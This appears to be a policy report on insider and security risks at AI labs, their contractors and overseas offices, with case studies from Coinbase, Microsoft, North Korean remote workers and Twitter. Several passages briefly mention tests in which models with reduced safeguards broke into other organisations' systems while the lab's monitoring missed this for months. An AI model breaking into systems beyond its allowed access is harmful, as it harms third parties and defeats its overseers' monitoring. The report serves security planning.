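Two security incidents tested these defences within months. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker had stolen an access key from a researcher's personal server and used it to run about $600,000 worth of AI model usage over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its ordinary work also involves very heavy use. The key worked only for public models because the researcher had no access to sensitive material. If METR had given everyone the same access, the attacker might have reached unreleased models.

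In the second incident, in May, attackers who may have been looking for frontier models probed METR's public systems. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to contain nothing sensitive but included some restricted model data. An outside researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had used it. Anthropic put the embedded team on Anthropic equipment, which should reduce the amount of confidential material that reaches METR's systems. This protects less against a careless conversation, or against a contractor who uses legitimate access to reach something else, as a member of the Mythos group reportedly did.

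Closeness to a lab can also weaken an evaluator's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small, that it has too many personal ties to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic could take away any power it has. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some lab staff. It also accepts in-kind donations. A developer had donated the $600,000 worth of usage that the attacker consumed.

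Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access. METR's right to publish without a veto partly answers the criticism, because METR can embarrass Anthropic even if it can't give the company orders. But Anthropic still controls the redactions. The arrangement is also voluntary. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss examiners whose conclusions it dislikes.

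An embedded team might have noticed that Anthropic wasn't properly monitoring outside evaluations, but its presence would not have disconnected Irregular's machines from the internet. Anthropic could go further and run tests like Irregular's on its own computers. It would then be responsible for both the instructions and the network, but models with reduced safeguards would be closer to its secrets. The tests in the July report ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so the models that broke into other organisations could not reach Claude's weights from there.

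## How have offshore insiders been recruited or misused in other industries?

No public case shows anyone stealing model weights from a lab's overseas office, so the better-documented examples of how insiders abroad can cause harm come from other industries. In the four cases below, criminals bribed support agents in India, Microsoft relied on supervisors who often could not judge the work of engineers in China, North Koreans got remote jobs under false identities, and Saudi Arabia recruited staff at Twitter.

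| Case | Where the worker was | Who employed the worker | What the worker could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | India | TaskUs, a contractor | Customers' personal records |
| Microsoft | China | Microsoft | US defence computer systems, under supervision |
| North Korean workers | Mostly abroad, posing as US residents | The companies they deceived | Varied with the job |
| Twitter | San Francisco | Twitter | Users' private details |

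### Bribery at Coinbase's contractor

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed on 15 May 2025 that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' records. The only contractor it is known to have dropped over the breach is TaskUs, a Texas company with a service centre in Indore, India. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that TaskUs had supplied Coinbase with support staff since 2017. According to a source cited in the article, TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month.

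The stolen records included names, addresses, account balances and passport images, which helped criminals pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to transfer their money. They did not include passwords or the keys that control a customer's cryptocurrency. The breach affected 69,461 people, according to a filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notifications*. According to Cryptonewz's *India Arrests Former Coinbase Support Agent Over Data Breach*, Coinbase first estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million, then reported $307 million in its second-quarter results, which works out to about $4,400 per affected customer.

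*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit against TaskUs that gives the most detailed account of the bribery. According to the complaint, one agent in Indore began stealing records in September 2024 and photographed as many as 200 accounts in a day. The criminals allegedly paid $200 a picture, about a third of a month's wages. At that price, 200 pictures would have earned her $40,000, more than four years' pay, so either the buyers did not pay for every picture or the complaint exaggerates.

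The complaint also alleges that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs rejects this and says it found only two dishonest employees. But in January 2025 it laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore because, according to the lawsuit, it could not identify everyone involved. TaskUs says the criminals also targeted Coinbase's own employees and other outsourcing firms.

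This dispute matters to any lab that requires two people to approve a sensitive action. If only two agents took bribes, requiring a supervisor's approval might have stopped them, but a second approver in the same office would have been little use if the supervisors were taking bribes too.

Coinbase's own monitoring caught some of the misuse. Its *Notice of Data Breach* says the company had detected agents opening records improperly and had fired them before the criminals demanded $20 million. Records of who opened which accounts were a better defence than software that blocks copying, because an agent who photographs a screen with a phone leaves no trace of the photo on the work computer but does leave a trace by opening the customer's account.

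It is less clear how quickly Coinbase understood the problem. Its Maine filing dates the breach to 26 December 2024 and the discovery to 11 May 2025, but HRD's *'We said no'* reports that the company's security monitoring had detected the improper access in the preceding months. Coinbase may have spotted individual agents early and learned how much they had taken only when the ransom demand arrived.

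Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions. It also ended its contract with TaskUs, opened a support centre in the United States and tightened its controls. In December 2025, police in Hyderabad arrested a former support agent (The Week, 2025). A year later, US prosecutors charged a Bronx man with stealing more than $6 million from over 50 Coinbase users by posing as the company's support staff (Waqas, 2026). There is no established link between him and the records from India.

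SQ Magazine (2026) reports that another Coinbase contractor improperly opened the records of about 30 customers in December 2025. That is a tiny fraction of the earlier total, but it is impossible to tell from one case whether the new controls limited the damage or the contractor sought fewer records.

The bribery was possible because there were poorly paid people whose ordinary work let them open records that criminals knew how to make money from. Low pay is common in AI data labelling too, and a labeller can photograph a screen as easily as a support agent can. But a labeller usually sees training examples and instructions, which are hard for a fraudster to use. A contractor who reads real users' conversations with a chatbot would pose a risk closer to the one Coinbase faced. An evaluator who can use an unreleased model also has access worth buying, as the Mythos case suggests.

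### Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, revealed the arrangement on 15 July 2025 in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley, 2025).

The US Department of Defense restricts who may handle its sensitive data, and only US citizens with security clearances may access the most sensitive. Microsoft therefore used Americans with clearances, known as "digital escorts", to oversee its foreign engineers' work. ProPublica found that the company developed this system to satisfy defence officials worried about its foreign employees.

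The escorts had the required nationality and clearances, but many lacked the technical skill to judge what the engineers were doing. An escort with little programming experience might confirm that an engineer was working on the agreed system but not be able to tell whether a repair script also created a backdoor. The engineer would then be effectively unsupervised, even though the company could truthfully say that a cleared American was watching.

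According to *Microsoft Says It Has Stopped Using China-Based Engineers to Support Defense Department* (Dudley, 2025), Microsoft said it also had an internal review called "Lockbox" that checks whether a request is safe, and Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, said it tested candidates' technical abilities and trained them. These responses show that the escorts were not the only protection, but reviewing a request would not necessarily catch a harmful step that an engineer added later.

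Within days, on 18 July, Microsoft said it had stopped using engineers in China for the Pentagon's cloud systems. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, wrote that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain or access them. In August, ProPublica reported that a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department did not mention its operations in China or its foreign engineers, although the company had repeatedly said it disclosed the arrangement. Hegseth announced an audit that month. By September the Pentagon had banned technology suppliers from using staff based in China for such work and was still investigating the escort programme, according to ProPublica (2025).

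ProPublica exposed a security weakness but no known theft. Experts told its reporters that the weakness was serious because Chinese law gives officials broad authority to collect data. An engineer in Dublin would not face the same pressure from the state, but moving the work there would not help an escort who could not understand it. Microsoft would not say whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the work or whether it would keep using escorts. It confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud service for other government customers.

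AI labs could easily make the same mistake. The SL5 draft standard also relies on escorts, who would be among the lab's most thoroughly vetted staff, but passing a background check does not mean they could recognise a malicious change to a server. The people who maintain the rented computers that hold copies of Claude's weights may pose a similar problem, since Anthropic has not disclosed who supervises them or how.

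Labs have one advantage over the Defense Department, which is that they employ many engineers who can read a contractor's code, but it is hard to find time for them to do so. Anthropic had plenty of experts and still missed the break-ins during Irregular's tests for months.

### North Koreans with false identities

North Korea earns money by placing workers in remote jobs at American companies, which usually believe they have hired someone in the United States. A worker applies under a stolen or invented identity. The company mails a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper keeps it running and installs remote-access software. The worker then logs in from China or elsewhere. Investigators call a home with many such machines a laptop farm.

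*DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) describes an indictment, announced by US authorities in October 2026, alleging that two Americans and ten people in China held jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 and collected about $3 million in pay. Authorities also seized roughly 187 computers and searched more than 40 homes in Texas. In a separate case, a scheme with two American organisers used at least 80 stolen identities to get work at more than 100 US companies and brought in more than $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

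These figures come to roughly $43,000 and $50,000 per company, which suggests that ordinary wages were the main source of income. But according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025), the FBI has warned that such workers also steal proprietary information and use stolen data for extortion. Otto describes cases in which workers threatened former managers after being fired and sent paid helpers to intimidate companies in person.

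North Korean workers have changed their methods in response to better detection. According to the FBI's latest advisory, they now pay Americans to attend interviews and take drug tests for them. They look for people with money problems, whom they consider easier to recruit. Some workers also hire freelancers in Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do the job. An employer whose records show an employee in Texas could therefore unknowingly have its work done by a freelancer in Nigeria, hired by a North Korean in China.

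Otto names no AI company among the 70 employers. This is only weak evidence that AI companies have been unaffected, because victims have little reason to identify themselves. North Korean hackers have also posed as AI firms offering jobs to steal data and cryptocurrency from applicants. An applicant who opened the fake employer's files on a work computer could also put their current employer at risk.

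The schemes work because many companies hire and manage people they never meet. This is also true of AI contracting, where labs have found workers through online marketplaces and data companies that recruit in many countries. A false identity would be harder to maintain in OpenAI's London research office, since the training post advertised there requires three days a week on site. A stand-in can get through an interview but would struggle to discuss experiments with colleagues for months. In this respect, an overseas office that a lab runs itself may be safer than remote work in the lab's home country.

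Stricter rules for staff abroad would not help here, as with Ding's stays in China, because the employer thinks the worker is in the United States. The FBI recommends several checks throughout employment, because the signs of fraud often look like normal remote work. It also warns that crude filters would reject qualified applicants.

### Saudi recruitment at Twitter's headquarters

Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from Twitter's head office in San Francisco from 2013 to 2015. The job gave him access to a tool that could retrieve users' private details (Collins, 2026). Prosecutors said he used the tool to find information about Saudi dissidents and passed that information to Saudi Arabia in return for bribes.

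The details included phone numbers and dates of birth, according to NBC News' *Former Twitter employee sentenced to more than three years in prison*. Prosecutors also accused a second former Twitter employee of accessing users' accounts. Leaks of such details can endanger dissidents by helping a hostile government identify and locate them.

A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, money laundering and falsifying a record. It acquitted him on several fraud charges, the Los Angeles Times (2022) reported. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence.

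In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned the record-falsification conviction of a man who had also been convicted of acting as a Saudi agent. The justices ruled that prosecutors should have brought the falsification charge in Seattle, where he created a false invoice at home, instead of in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). The ruling left his foreign-agent conviction in place.

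To get information from Twitter, the Saudi government needed an employee with access to it, not a Twitter office in Riyadh. Abouammo's work on the Middle East made him an obvious person to approach. It is hard to see why someone who managed media partnerships needed to look up dissidents' phone numbers. If Twitter had limited the lookup tool to people who needed it for specific tasks, he would have had much less to sell, whichever office he worked in.

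The same conditions exist at AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic hold conversations in which users may reveal their politics, health or confidential sources, and a government could want these as much as Saudi Arabia wanted phone numbers. Some staff have to examine these conversations to detect abuse. An employee in San Francisco with broad access to them could be a better target for a foreign intelligence service than a researcher in London who never sees them.

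### How far these cases apply to AI labs

These cases cannot be used to calculate how often insiders abroad betray their employers. TaskUs, for example, found two dishonest agents and laid off 226 people in Indore. If the 226 were the whole team, just under 1% of it was dishonest, about 18 times the yearly rate of 0.05% assumed earlier for people at AI labs. But Indore attracted attention because of a breach, so an average that included outsourcing centres where nobody took a bribe would be lower. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate that average.

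The lawsuit also alleges that the first agents bribed in Indore recruited their colleagues to take bribes too. A lab might face the same danger in a small overseas office where everyone knows each other, but also in a close-knit team at headquarters.

The Coinbase case differs most from frontier AI work in what insiders could take. Coinbase's agents had to open customers' records to do their jobs, and criminals could profit from each photographed record. Few AI contractors are likely to have access to model weights, and nobody can steal a frontier model by photographing a screen.

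Specialists' priorities partly reflect this difference. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government what would most improve AI security. Two of the ten highest-ranked measures were hardware protections that would make weights harder to steal, even for some people with access to the machines. Better vetting of people with access to sensitive AI capabilities was on the wider agenda but not in the top ten. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to labs but does not list staff vetting among them.

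Hardware protection for model weights would do little to stop the leaks most like those at Coinbase and Twitter. A contractor can photograph confidential instructions or a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and an employee can look up a user's conversations. To protect this material, a lab depends much more on limiting what each person can open and noticing when someone opens too much.

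## Does moving engineering abroad lower quality or expose secrets?

Research on offshoring gives a better idea of how engineering abroad usually turns out than the cases of bribery and false identities, which became public because something had gone wrong. The research compares large numbers of ordinary projects, though none of the main studies covered an AI lab and most are more than ten years old. They suggest that splitting a task between sites slows it down but doesn't necessarily make software less reliable, and that a company may be able to protect some secrets by giving each site only part of them.

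### Slower work at Lucent

*An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (Herbsleb and Mockus, 2003) measured how long two departments of Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, took to change their software. The records covered every change between July 1997 and July 1999: 2,227 in a department with staff in Britain, Germany and India, and 4,974 in one with staff in the American Midwest and Ireland.

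In the British-German-Indian department, a change took on average about 5 days from the first edit to the last if everyone involved worked at the same site, and 12.7 days if they did not. In the American-Irish department, the averages were 7 and 18 days. In both departments, changes split across sites took roughly two and a half times as long.

The gap disappeared when the researchers compared changes that were alike in other ways, including the number of people involved. Changes split between sites involved more people, and changes with more people took longer. Larger or more wide-ranging changes also took longer, but they were not especially likely to be split between sites.

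Distance may still have done harm. If a programmer in Germany has to bring in a colleague in Britain who understands a piece of code, the need for an extra person is a drawback of splitting the work. This also affects insider risk, because each extra person may need access to code that a team at one site could have kept to itself.

A survey of the British-German-Indian department suggests why more people became involved. In an average week, staff dealt with 16 colleagues at their own site and about five elsewhere, and they found it harder to work out whom to contact at a distant site. Delays averaged 2.4 days when they were waiting for an answer from another site and 0.9 days when they were waiting for one from their own. They said they helped distant colleagues as much as nearby ones but got less help from them. They did not report more disagreement about priorities.

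In a case study of a software project split between sites, Herbsleb and Grinter found that the hardest part was fitting the components together, largely because people at different sites lacked the informal conversations in which they would have noticed a mismatch.

### Almost no extra failures in Windows Vista

Slow work can still be good. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird and colleagues (2009) studied more than 3,000 program files in Microsoft's Windows Vista. They recorded where each file's programmers worked and counted the file's failures in the six months after release. Files whose programmers were spread across regions had 9.2% more failures than the others.

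Much of that small difference came from the size of the teams. A comparison of six levels of distance, adjusted for the number of programmers, found statistically reliable increases in failures only for people who worked on the same campus but used different cafeterias (4%) and for people on different campuses (6%). A 6% increase would raise a file's failures from 4 to 4.24. Another test found a statistically reliable difference of less than 9% when programmers worked on different continents.

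Bird and colleagues compared files developed in one place with files developed across several, and found almost no difference in their size, complexity, testing or links to other files. They checked this because managers might have kept the difficult parts in one place, which would have made splitting the rest look safer than it was.

A limitation that matters more for AI labs is that the study measured the effect of splitting work between places, not of moving it from one country to another. It counted a file written entirely in one building in Hyderabad as the work of a single site, just like one written entirely at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond.

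Microsoft also put a lot of effort into its overseas work. At the start of the project, it sent experienced engineers and executives, most of them originally from India, to Hyderabad. Teams took turns staying late or arriving early for calls. Every site used the same tools, one programmer was in charge of each piece of code, and engineers in different countries often had the same manager. No site had to fear that Microsoft would close it if another site did better. Bird and colleagues think these practices helped but did not test whether they did.

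At Microsoft, organisational structure seems to have mattered more to software quality than geography. *The influence of organizational structure on software quality* (Nagappan, Murphy and Basili) found that measures of organisational complexity helped predict which parts of Windows Vista would fail. Bird and colleagues concluded that a team spread across several countries but within one part of the company would do better than a team in one place drawn from many parts. This fits the failures in Irregular's tests, where Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular ran the machines. But both Vista studies concern divisions within Microsoft, and Bird and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to outsourcing.

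Bird and colleagues cite a less reassuring study of 42 projects, in which the more dispersed ones had lower productivity and quality, although good quality management greatly reduced the effect. They also cite research on IBM's Jazz project, which was spread over five sites, where distance had very little effect on how long tasks took. How a company runs its sites may explain much of the variation.

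In 2022, researchers from Microsoft and several universities reported how the pandemic switch to remote work changed communication among about 61,000 of the company's American employees in the first half of 2020. The switch led people to spend less time with colleagues outside their usual groups and to replace some live conversation with email and messages. The researchers did not measure the quality of the work, but the results suggest that a lab whose San Francisco staff often work from home may have some of the problems people associate with overseas offices.

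### Worse compliance at drug plants in Puerto Rico

Research on drug factories supports the view that quality falls when work moves. John Gray, Aleda Roth and Michael Leiblein matched 30 plants in Puerto Rico with 30 similar ones on the US mainland, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study finds quality risk gap between U.S., Puerto Rico plants*. Both plants in each pair belonged to the same American company rather than to a contractor, so the results apply to captive centres.

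The researchers studied "quality risk", which Gray, Roth and Tomlin's *Contract manufacturing and quality risk* defines as a plant's tendency to break required procedures. They used reports from 1994 to 2007 by inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator. Four independent experts scored the reports, according to Pharmafile's *Offshoring pharma manufacturing increases risk, says study*. Ohio State University's *Assessing The Quality Risk of Offshore Manufacturing* reports that the risk was higher in Puerto Rico.

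Puerto Rico is a US territory and the same regulator oversees its plants, so different drug rules cannot explain the gap. According to Fierce Pharma's *Study: quality problems more common at offshore plants*, distance from headquarters, local education levels and a shortage of other drug plants nearby could not explain it either. The researchers blamed cultural differences, especially language, which they said made it harder for headquarters to share knowledge and train workers. This explanation is plausible, but ruling out several other causes does not prove it.

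Gray expected larger gaps in countries that are poorer and less like the United States. Later inspections only partly support this. Between 2009 and 2014, FDA inspectors were somewhat more likely to find serious problems in Asia than in the United States, but much less likely to find them in Europe, according to Citeline's *Despite Globalization, Three Quarters of Serious Issues FDA Found Were in US*. The inspections did not compare matched plants, but the difference between Asia and Europe is a reason to doubt that "abroad" is a useful category. The raw counts are misleading, since the United States had nearly three-quarters of the serious problems partly because the FDA inspected more plants there.

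### Why software and drugs gave different results

The Puerto Rico study compared a whole operation that a company had moved there with a similar operation on the mainland. The Microsoft study compared people who worked on one product, Vista, from several places with people who worked on it in the same place. Vista could therefore have had almost no penalty for split teams even if files written in one country had been worse than files written in another.

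The two studies also measured quality at different stages. At Microsoft, a programmer's mistake counted as a failure only if it got past the company's common testing and integration, where colleagues elsewhere had a chance to catch it. FDA inspectors looked at how a plant worked from day to day. Managers at headquarters can't easily see whether a night shift in Puerto Rico follows their cleaning procedure.

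AI labs do both kinds of work. Writing training code in London is more like writing part of Vista, because researchers in San Francisco can review and run the code before anyone relies on it. Guarding a server room, handling confidential documents or checking that a test machine has no internet access is more like running a drug plant, because a lapse may leave no trace in the finished model. Anthropic took months to discover the break-ins during Irregular's tests. The Vista result is therefore weak evidence that an overseas office will follow security procedures, even if its code is excellent.

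### The costs companies overlook

Offshoring also tends to save less than managers expect. *Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring* (Larsen, Manning and Pedersen, 2013) surveyed 183 American and European firms about 531 offshoring projects. IT services and call centres were the most common types, and a tenth of the projects were in engineering.

On average, savings fell short of expectations by 6.7 percentage points of total costs. A firm that expected to save 30% would have saved about 23%. Just over half the projects met expectations, while about a fifth missed them by more than ten points. The average somewhat overstates the shortfall because the researchers left out the few projects that saved more than expected. It also depends on managers' memories of what they had expected.

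The shortfall averaged 5.3 points in captive centres and 7.9 points with contractors. Actual savings were about the same, but managers had expected more from contractors. In captive centres, the shortfall grew as companies spread more kinds of work and more employees over more countries. With contractors, it grew with the complexity of the task. A lab might therefore estimate the cost of simple data labelling fairly accurately but badly underestimate the cost of having a contractor build elaborate hacking tests.

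Managers can miss the cost of security. Larsen and colleagues list protecting a company's knowledge and monitoring its overseas units among the possible sources of hidden costs. In a later article, Larsen adds that local wages often rise more than firms expect and that overseas work needs more supervision than they planned. A lab that moved work abroad to save money might be tempted to cut that supervision if it saved less than expected. This could be a danger in low-paid contract work, though it is not an obvious one at OpenAI's highly paid London office.

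### Giving each site only part of a secret

Companies do research even in countries where courts give inventions little protection. Zhao (2006), in *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, tried to explain why. Such countries may have many talented engineers whom local firms can't pay well, because imitators would take most of the profit from anything the engineers invent. A multinational can hire these engineers cheaply if it can protect their work without relying on the courts.

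In a 2003 draft of the paper, Zhao describes interviews at multinational companies' research labs in Beijing and Shanghai. Staff there did not worry much about imitation. Some said outsiders lacked the expertise to copy their work. Others saw no reason for anyone to steal it because, for example, software written for Intel's chips was useless without the chips. The companies combined the results into products elsewhere, usually at headquarters. When a project was close to becoming a product, a company might watch it more carefully or move it out of China.

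Zhao models this strategy with a product made of two parts. The whole product is worth *V* to the firm, and the parts are worth *a* and *b* separately. The chance of a leak is *p* at home and *q* abroad. If the firm develops the part worth *a* at home and the part worth *b* abroad, its expected loss is *pa* + *qb* + *pq*(*V* − *a* − *b*). The last term is small because an imitator gets the value of the combination only if both parts leak.

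Suppose the product is worth 100, each of its two parts is worth 10 on its own, and each part has a 5% chance of leaking at home and a 30% chance abroad. With one part in each country, the firm expects to lose 0.5 from the part at home, 3 from the part abroad and a further 1.2 from the chance that both leak, or 4.7 in total.

| Illustrative case | Both parts at home | One part abroad | Both parts abroad |
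|---|---|---|---|
| Each part is worth 10 alone | 1.2 | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| One part, which goes abroad first, is worth 80 alone; the other is worth 10 | 4.5 | 24.7 | 27.9 |

In the top row, moving one part abroad adds only 3.5 to the expected loss, so the move makes sense if it saves the firm more than that after extra coordination costs. In the bottom row, the move adds about 20, because the part sent abroad is valuable to anyone who gets it.

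The calculation also assumes that a leak abroad exposes only the part developed there. If staff abroad can open the files for both parts, the expected loss in the top row rises from 4.7 to about 30. Dividing the work therefore protects the secret only if the company also limits who can open the code for each part.

Zhao tested the theory on the patents of 1,567 American firms. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so an invention cited mainly by its own company is probably most useful to that company. As the theory predicts, companies made more internal use of technologies they developed in countries with weak protection. Companies that did research in those countries also had more closely linked inventions overall.

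These results show how companies organised their research, but not how often anyone stole it. Zhao acknowledges in the draft that labs in countries with less local expertise might have relied on headquarters for reasons unrelated to theft. And patents are public, whereas an AI lab's most valuable methods are secret.

Alcácer and Zhao (2012), in *Local R&D Strategies and Multilocation Firms*, provide more direct evidence from the semiconductor industry. They studied 16 leading chip companies between 1998 and 2001, using data on 23,675 patented inventions from across the industry. When a company did research near direct competitors, it relied more on teams that spanned several sites. In a 2009 draft, inventions from the places with the greatest number of direct competitors were cited an average of 1.72 times by their own company, compared with 0.52 in the places with the fewest. The presence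 of universities and other nonprofits made no clear difference.

Neighbouring competitors also made less use of a company's knowledge when its sites were more closely linked. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect if dividing knowledge helps protect it. Both this study and Zhao's cover companies' own research networks, so they don't show that a lab could protect a secret by dividing it among contractors.

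The chip study also suggests that a lab should worry about rivals near its home offices. OpenAI's London researchers work in the same city as Google DeepMind's, but xAI's alleged leak involved an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI without leaving California. If nearby rivals are a reason to divide knowledge, they are at least as strong a reason in San Francisco as in London.

### Can a lab divide its code, tests and weights?

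Parts of a training codebase can be separated from the rest. Software that schedules jobs on a lab's own computers may be of little use elsewhere, much like the software for Intel's chips. A data-processing team can also work without seeing the model's architecture. But it is hard to tell what a component is worth to an outsider. At Ding's trial, for example, experts disagreed about Google's designs.

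The strategy's main weakness is that it offers less protection against a rival lab, which already has the other components and may be able to fit the stolen one into its own system. Zhao wrote that people could take only "abstract algorithms, theoretical development, and experiment reports" from the Chinese labs. That was reassuring for a company selling finished software, but an AI lab's algorithmic insights consist of such things.

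What researchers need to know also limits how finely a lab can divide access to its code. The lab can hide unrelated projects from someone investigating why a new model performs worse than an old one, but that person needs to see the data, code and results that might explain the problem.

An evaluation suite is easier to divide. If a contractor writes 200 of 10,000 questions and sees none of the others, it can leak only 2% of the test. Suppose a model would normally answer half of those 200 correctly, but gets them all right because they leaked into its training data. Its overall score would rise by one percentage point. Dividing the work is less effective for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, because a single leaked prompt may be enough to cause harm.

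Splitting the running of a test between teams is riskier than splitting the writing of its questions, because someone has to check that the instructions, machines and targets fit together. Nobody did this properly in Irregular's tests. A lab could let separate teams write the questions but make one person responsible for checking the complete set-up.

A lab can divide model weights more easily in storage than in use. It could keep half of the file in each of two countries, or encrypt the file and keep the key elsewhere, so that a thief with access to only one site could not use the model. But the computers that run a model need all its weights. Large models run on many chips that each hold a portion of the weights. Because these chips exchange data constantly, they are usually in one data centre, where the same administrators may control all of them.

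Unlike the projects Zhao saw in China, a complete set of weights keeps almost all its value when someone copies the file. After LLaMA leaked, strangers ran it without help from Meta. Zhao's model also covers only the company's lost income, not the harm someone could do with a stolen AI model.

Limiting what sites share with each other can also make the work worse. Microsoft's engineers shared tools and managers and had frequent calls. Lucent's delays show that work can slow down when people don't know whom to ask. Lucent's arrangement with an Indian contractor suggests that a compromise is possible. The contractor had only restricted access to Lucent's internal network but otherwise took part in projects much as Lucent's own sites did. Herbsleb and Mockus do not give separate results for the contractor, so it is unclear whether the restriction slowed the work.

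### How turnover brings the pieces back together

Dividing a secret among sites works less well if a rival can hire people from each of them. The studies of quality, cost and patents above do not measure staff turnover, but contractors' own figures show that it can be high and change quickly. Infosys, one of India's largest IT contractors, reported that about 28% of its IT services staff had left voluntarily in the year to June 2022. By March 2024, the yearly figure had fallen to about 13%. Companies rarely publish separate figures for their captive centres, so it is hard to tell whether people stay longer there.

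Suppose, for example, that a lab divides knowledge of a method among three sites, with ten people at each who know only that site's part. Each person has a 5% chance of joining a particular rival in any year, and the lab replaces everyone who leaves. Within a year, the rival has a 40% chance of hiring at least one person from a given site, but only a 6% chance of doing so from all three. Over three years, the chance of hiring from all three rises to 48%. If each person's yearly chance of joining the rival is 10% instead, the three-year figure is 88%.

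The example assumes that the method stays secret and useful for three years and that former employees are willing to reveal it, even if doing so breaches their contracts or the law. If other labs discover the method within six months, turnover matters much less. Dividing an insight among sites is therefore better for delaying a rival than for keeping the insight secret permanently, and the delay is longest where turnover is low.

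High turnover is another reason other projects might not match Vista's quality. Microsoft tried to keep the same people in charge of each piece of code, and most of Vista's developers stayed at one location throughout the study period. An office that keeps losing the people who understand its code would have trouble maintaining that continuity, whether it belongs to the lab or to a contractor.

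## Do safety norms reach overseas offices and contractors?

Safety culture includes people's willingness to speak up when they notice a danger, which studies of code quality can't show. Researchers have studied safety culture mostly in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries.

### What safety culture means

An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl disaster. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that ensure safety issues have overriding priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The agency's 2016 standard uses nearly the same words, according to *Safety culture* (2019), an entry in ICRPaedia, an online guide to radiation protection.

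Managers are responsible for the framework, which includes clear duties, good training and enough staff to work without rushing. The rest depends on how individuals respond. A technician who mechanically completes a checklist has followed the procedure, but the group also wanted technicians to know what could go wrong and to stop if something looked odd.

The group expected every company to say it already did all this, so it added more than 140 questions for organisations to ask themselves. These included what a maintenance worker would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked wrong, whether people report mistakes that had no visible effect, and whether managers use the delay when a safety problem holds up a reactor's restart to show that safety comes first. The group meant the questions to provoke thought and offered no way to score the answers.

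### How to measure it

Surveys are the usual way to compare sites, but staff may give the answers their employer wants. Reader, Noort and colleagues (2015), in *Safety sans frontières*, kept the countries in their survey of air-traffic staff anonymous, partly because they feared that public pressure over a bad score would lead organisations to hide problems or encourage staff to answer favourably. They also found signs in every region that some people tended to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Questionnaires written for Western workplaces have sometimes worked poorly in Asia, which is a problem for any lab that wants to compare its San Francisco and Tokyo offices.

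Near-miss reports record mistakes that could have caused harm but didn't. A low number can mean that few such mistakes happen or that people are afraid to report them. Suppose one office has 40 near misses a year and reports 80% of them, while another has 100 and reports 20%. Headquarters would receive 32 reports from the first and 20 from the second, so the more dangerous office would look safer.

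Willingness to stop work is closer to what a lab wants to know, but staff rarely have occasion to show it. If nobody in an office has ever halted a test, there may have been no reason to, or staff may have been afraid to. A manager can ask staff what they would do, but this again relies on what people say about themselves.

### Do norms spread inside one company?

A subsidiary has to satisfy both its parent company and the laws, customs and expectations of the country where it operates. *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations* (Kostova and Roth, 2002) uses this double pressure to help explain why subsidiaries of the same company adopt a practice differently. The paper distinguishes between carrying out a practice and believing in it, and describes adoption as ceremonial when a subsidiary does only the first. Both the host country's institutions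 and the subsidiary's relationship with its parent affected how subsidiaries adopted the practice.

The study examined quality management, but its distinction between following a practice and valuing it also applies to safety at AI labs. Every engineer in a new overseas office could complete the security training and sign the right forms while regarding both as a nuisance imposed by the head office in California. A lab that counted only completed courses couldn't tell that office from one where people took the rules seriously.

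Ceremonial compliance also happens in domestic workplaces. Schein (2014), an organisational psychologist, described a hospital where rules and persuasion had failed to get doctors to wash their hands often enough. When someone sincerely asked them why, they said it was inconvenient and took too long. Their answer led to the easy-to-use dispensers now found all over hospitals. If an overseas office ignores a rule, its staff may have a practical reason that headquarters has never asked about.

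### Air-traffic staff in 17 countries

Reader and colleagues provide the best international comparison. They analysed survey answers from 5,176 operational staff, mostly people such as air-traffic controllers, and 1,230 managers in 17 European countries between 2011 and 2013. One part covered incident reporting: whether the organisation is fair to people who report incidents, encourages them to voice concerns, and tells them what happened as a result. Higher scores are better.

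| Region | Operational staff | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.08 | 4.17 |
| Western Europe | 3.23 | 3.42 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.00 | 3.37 |
| Southern Europe | 2.26 | 3.55 |

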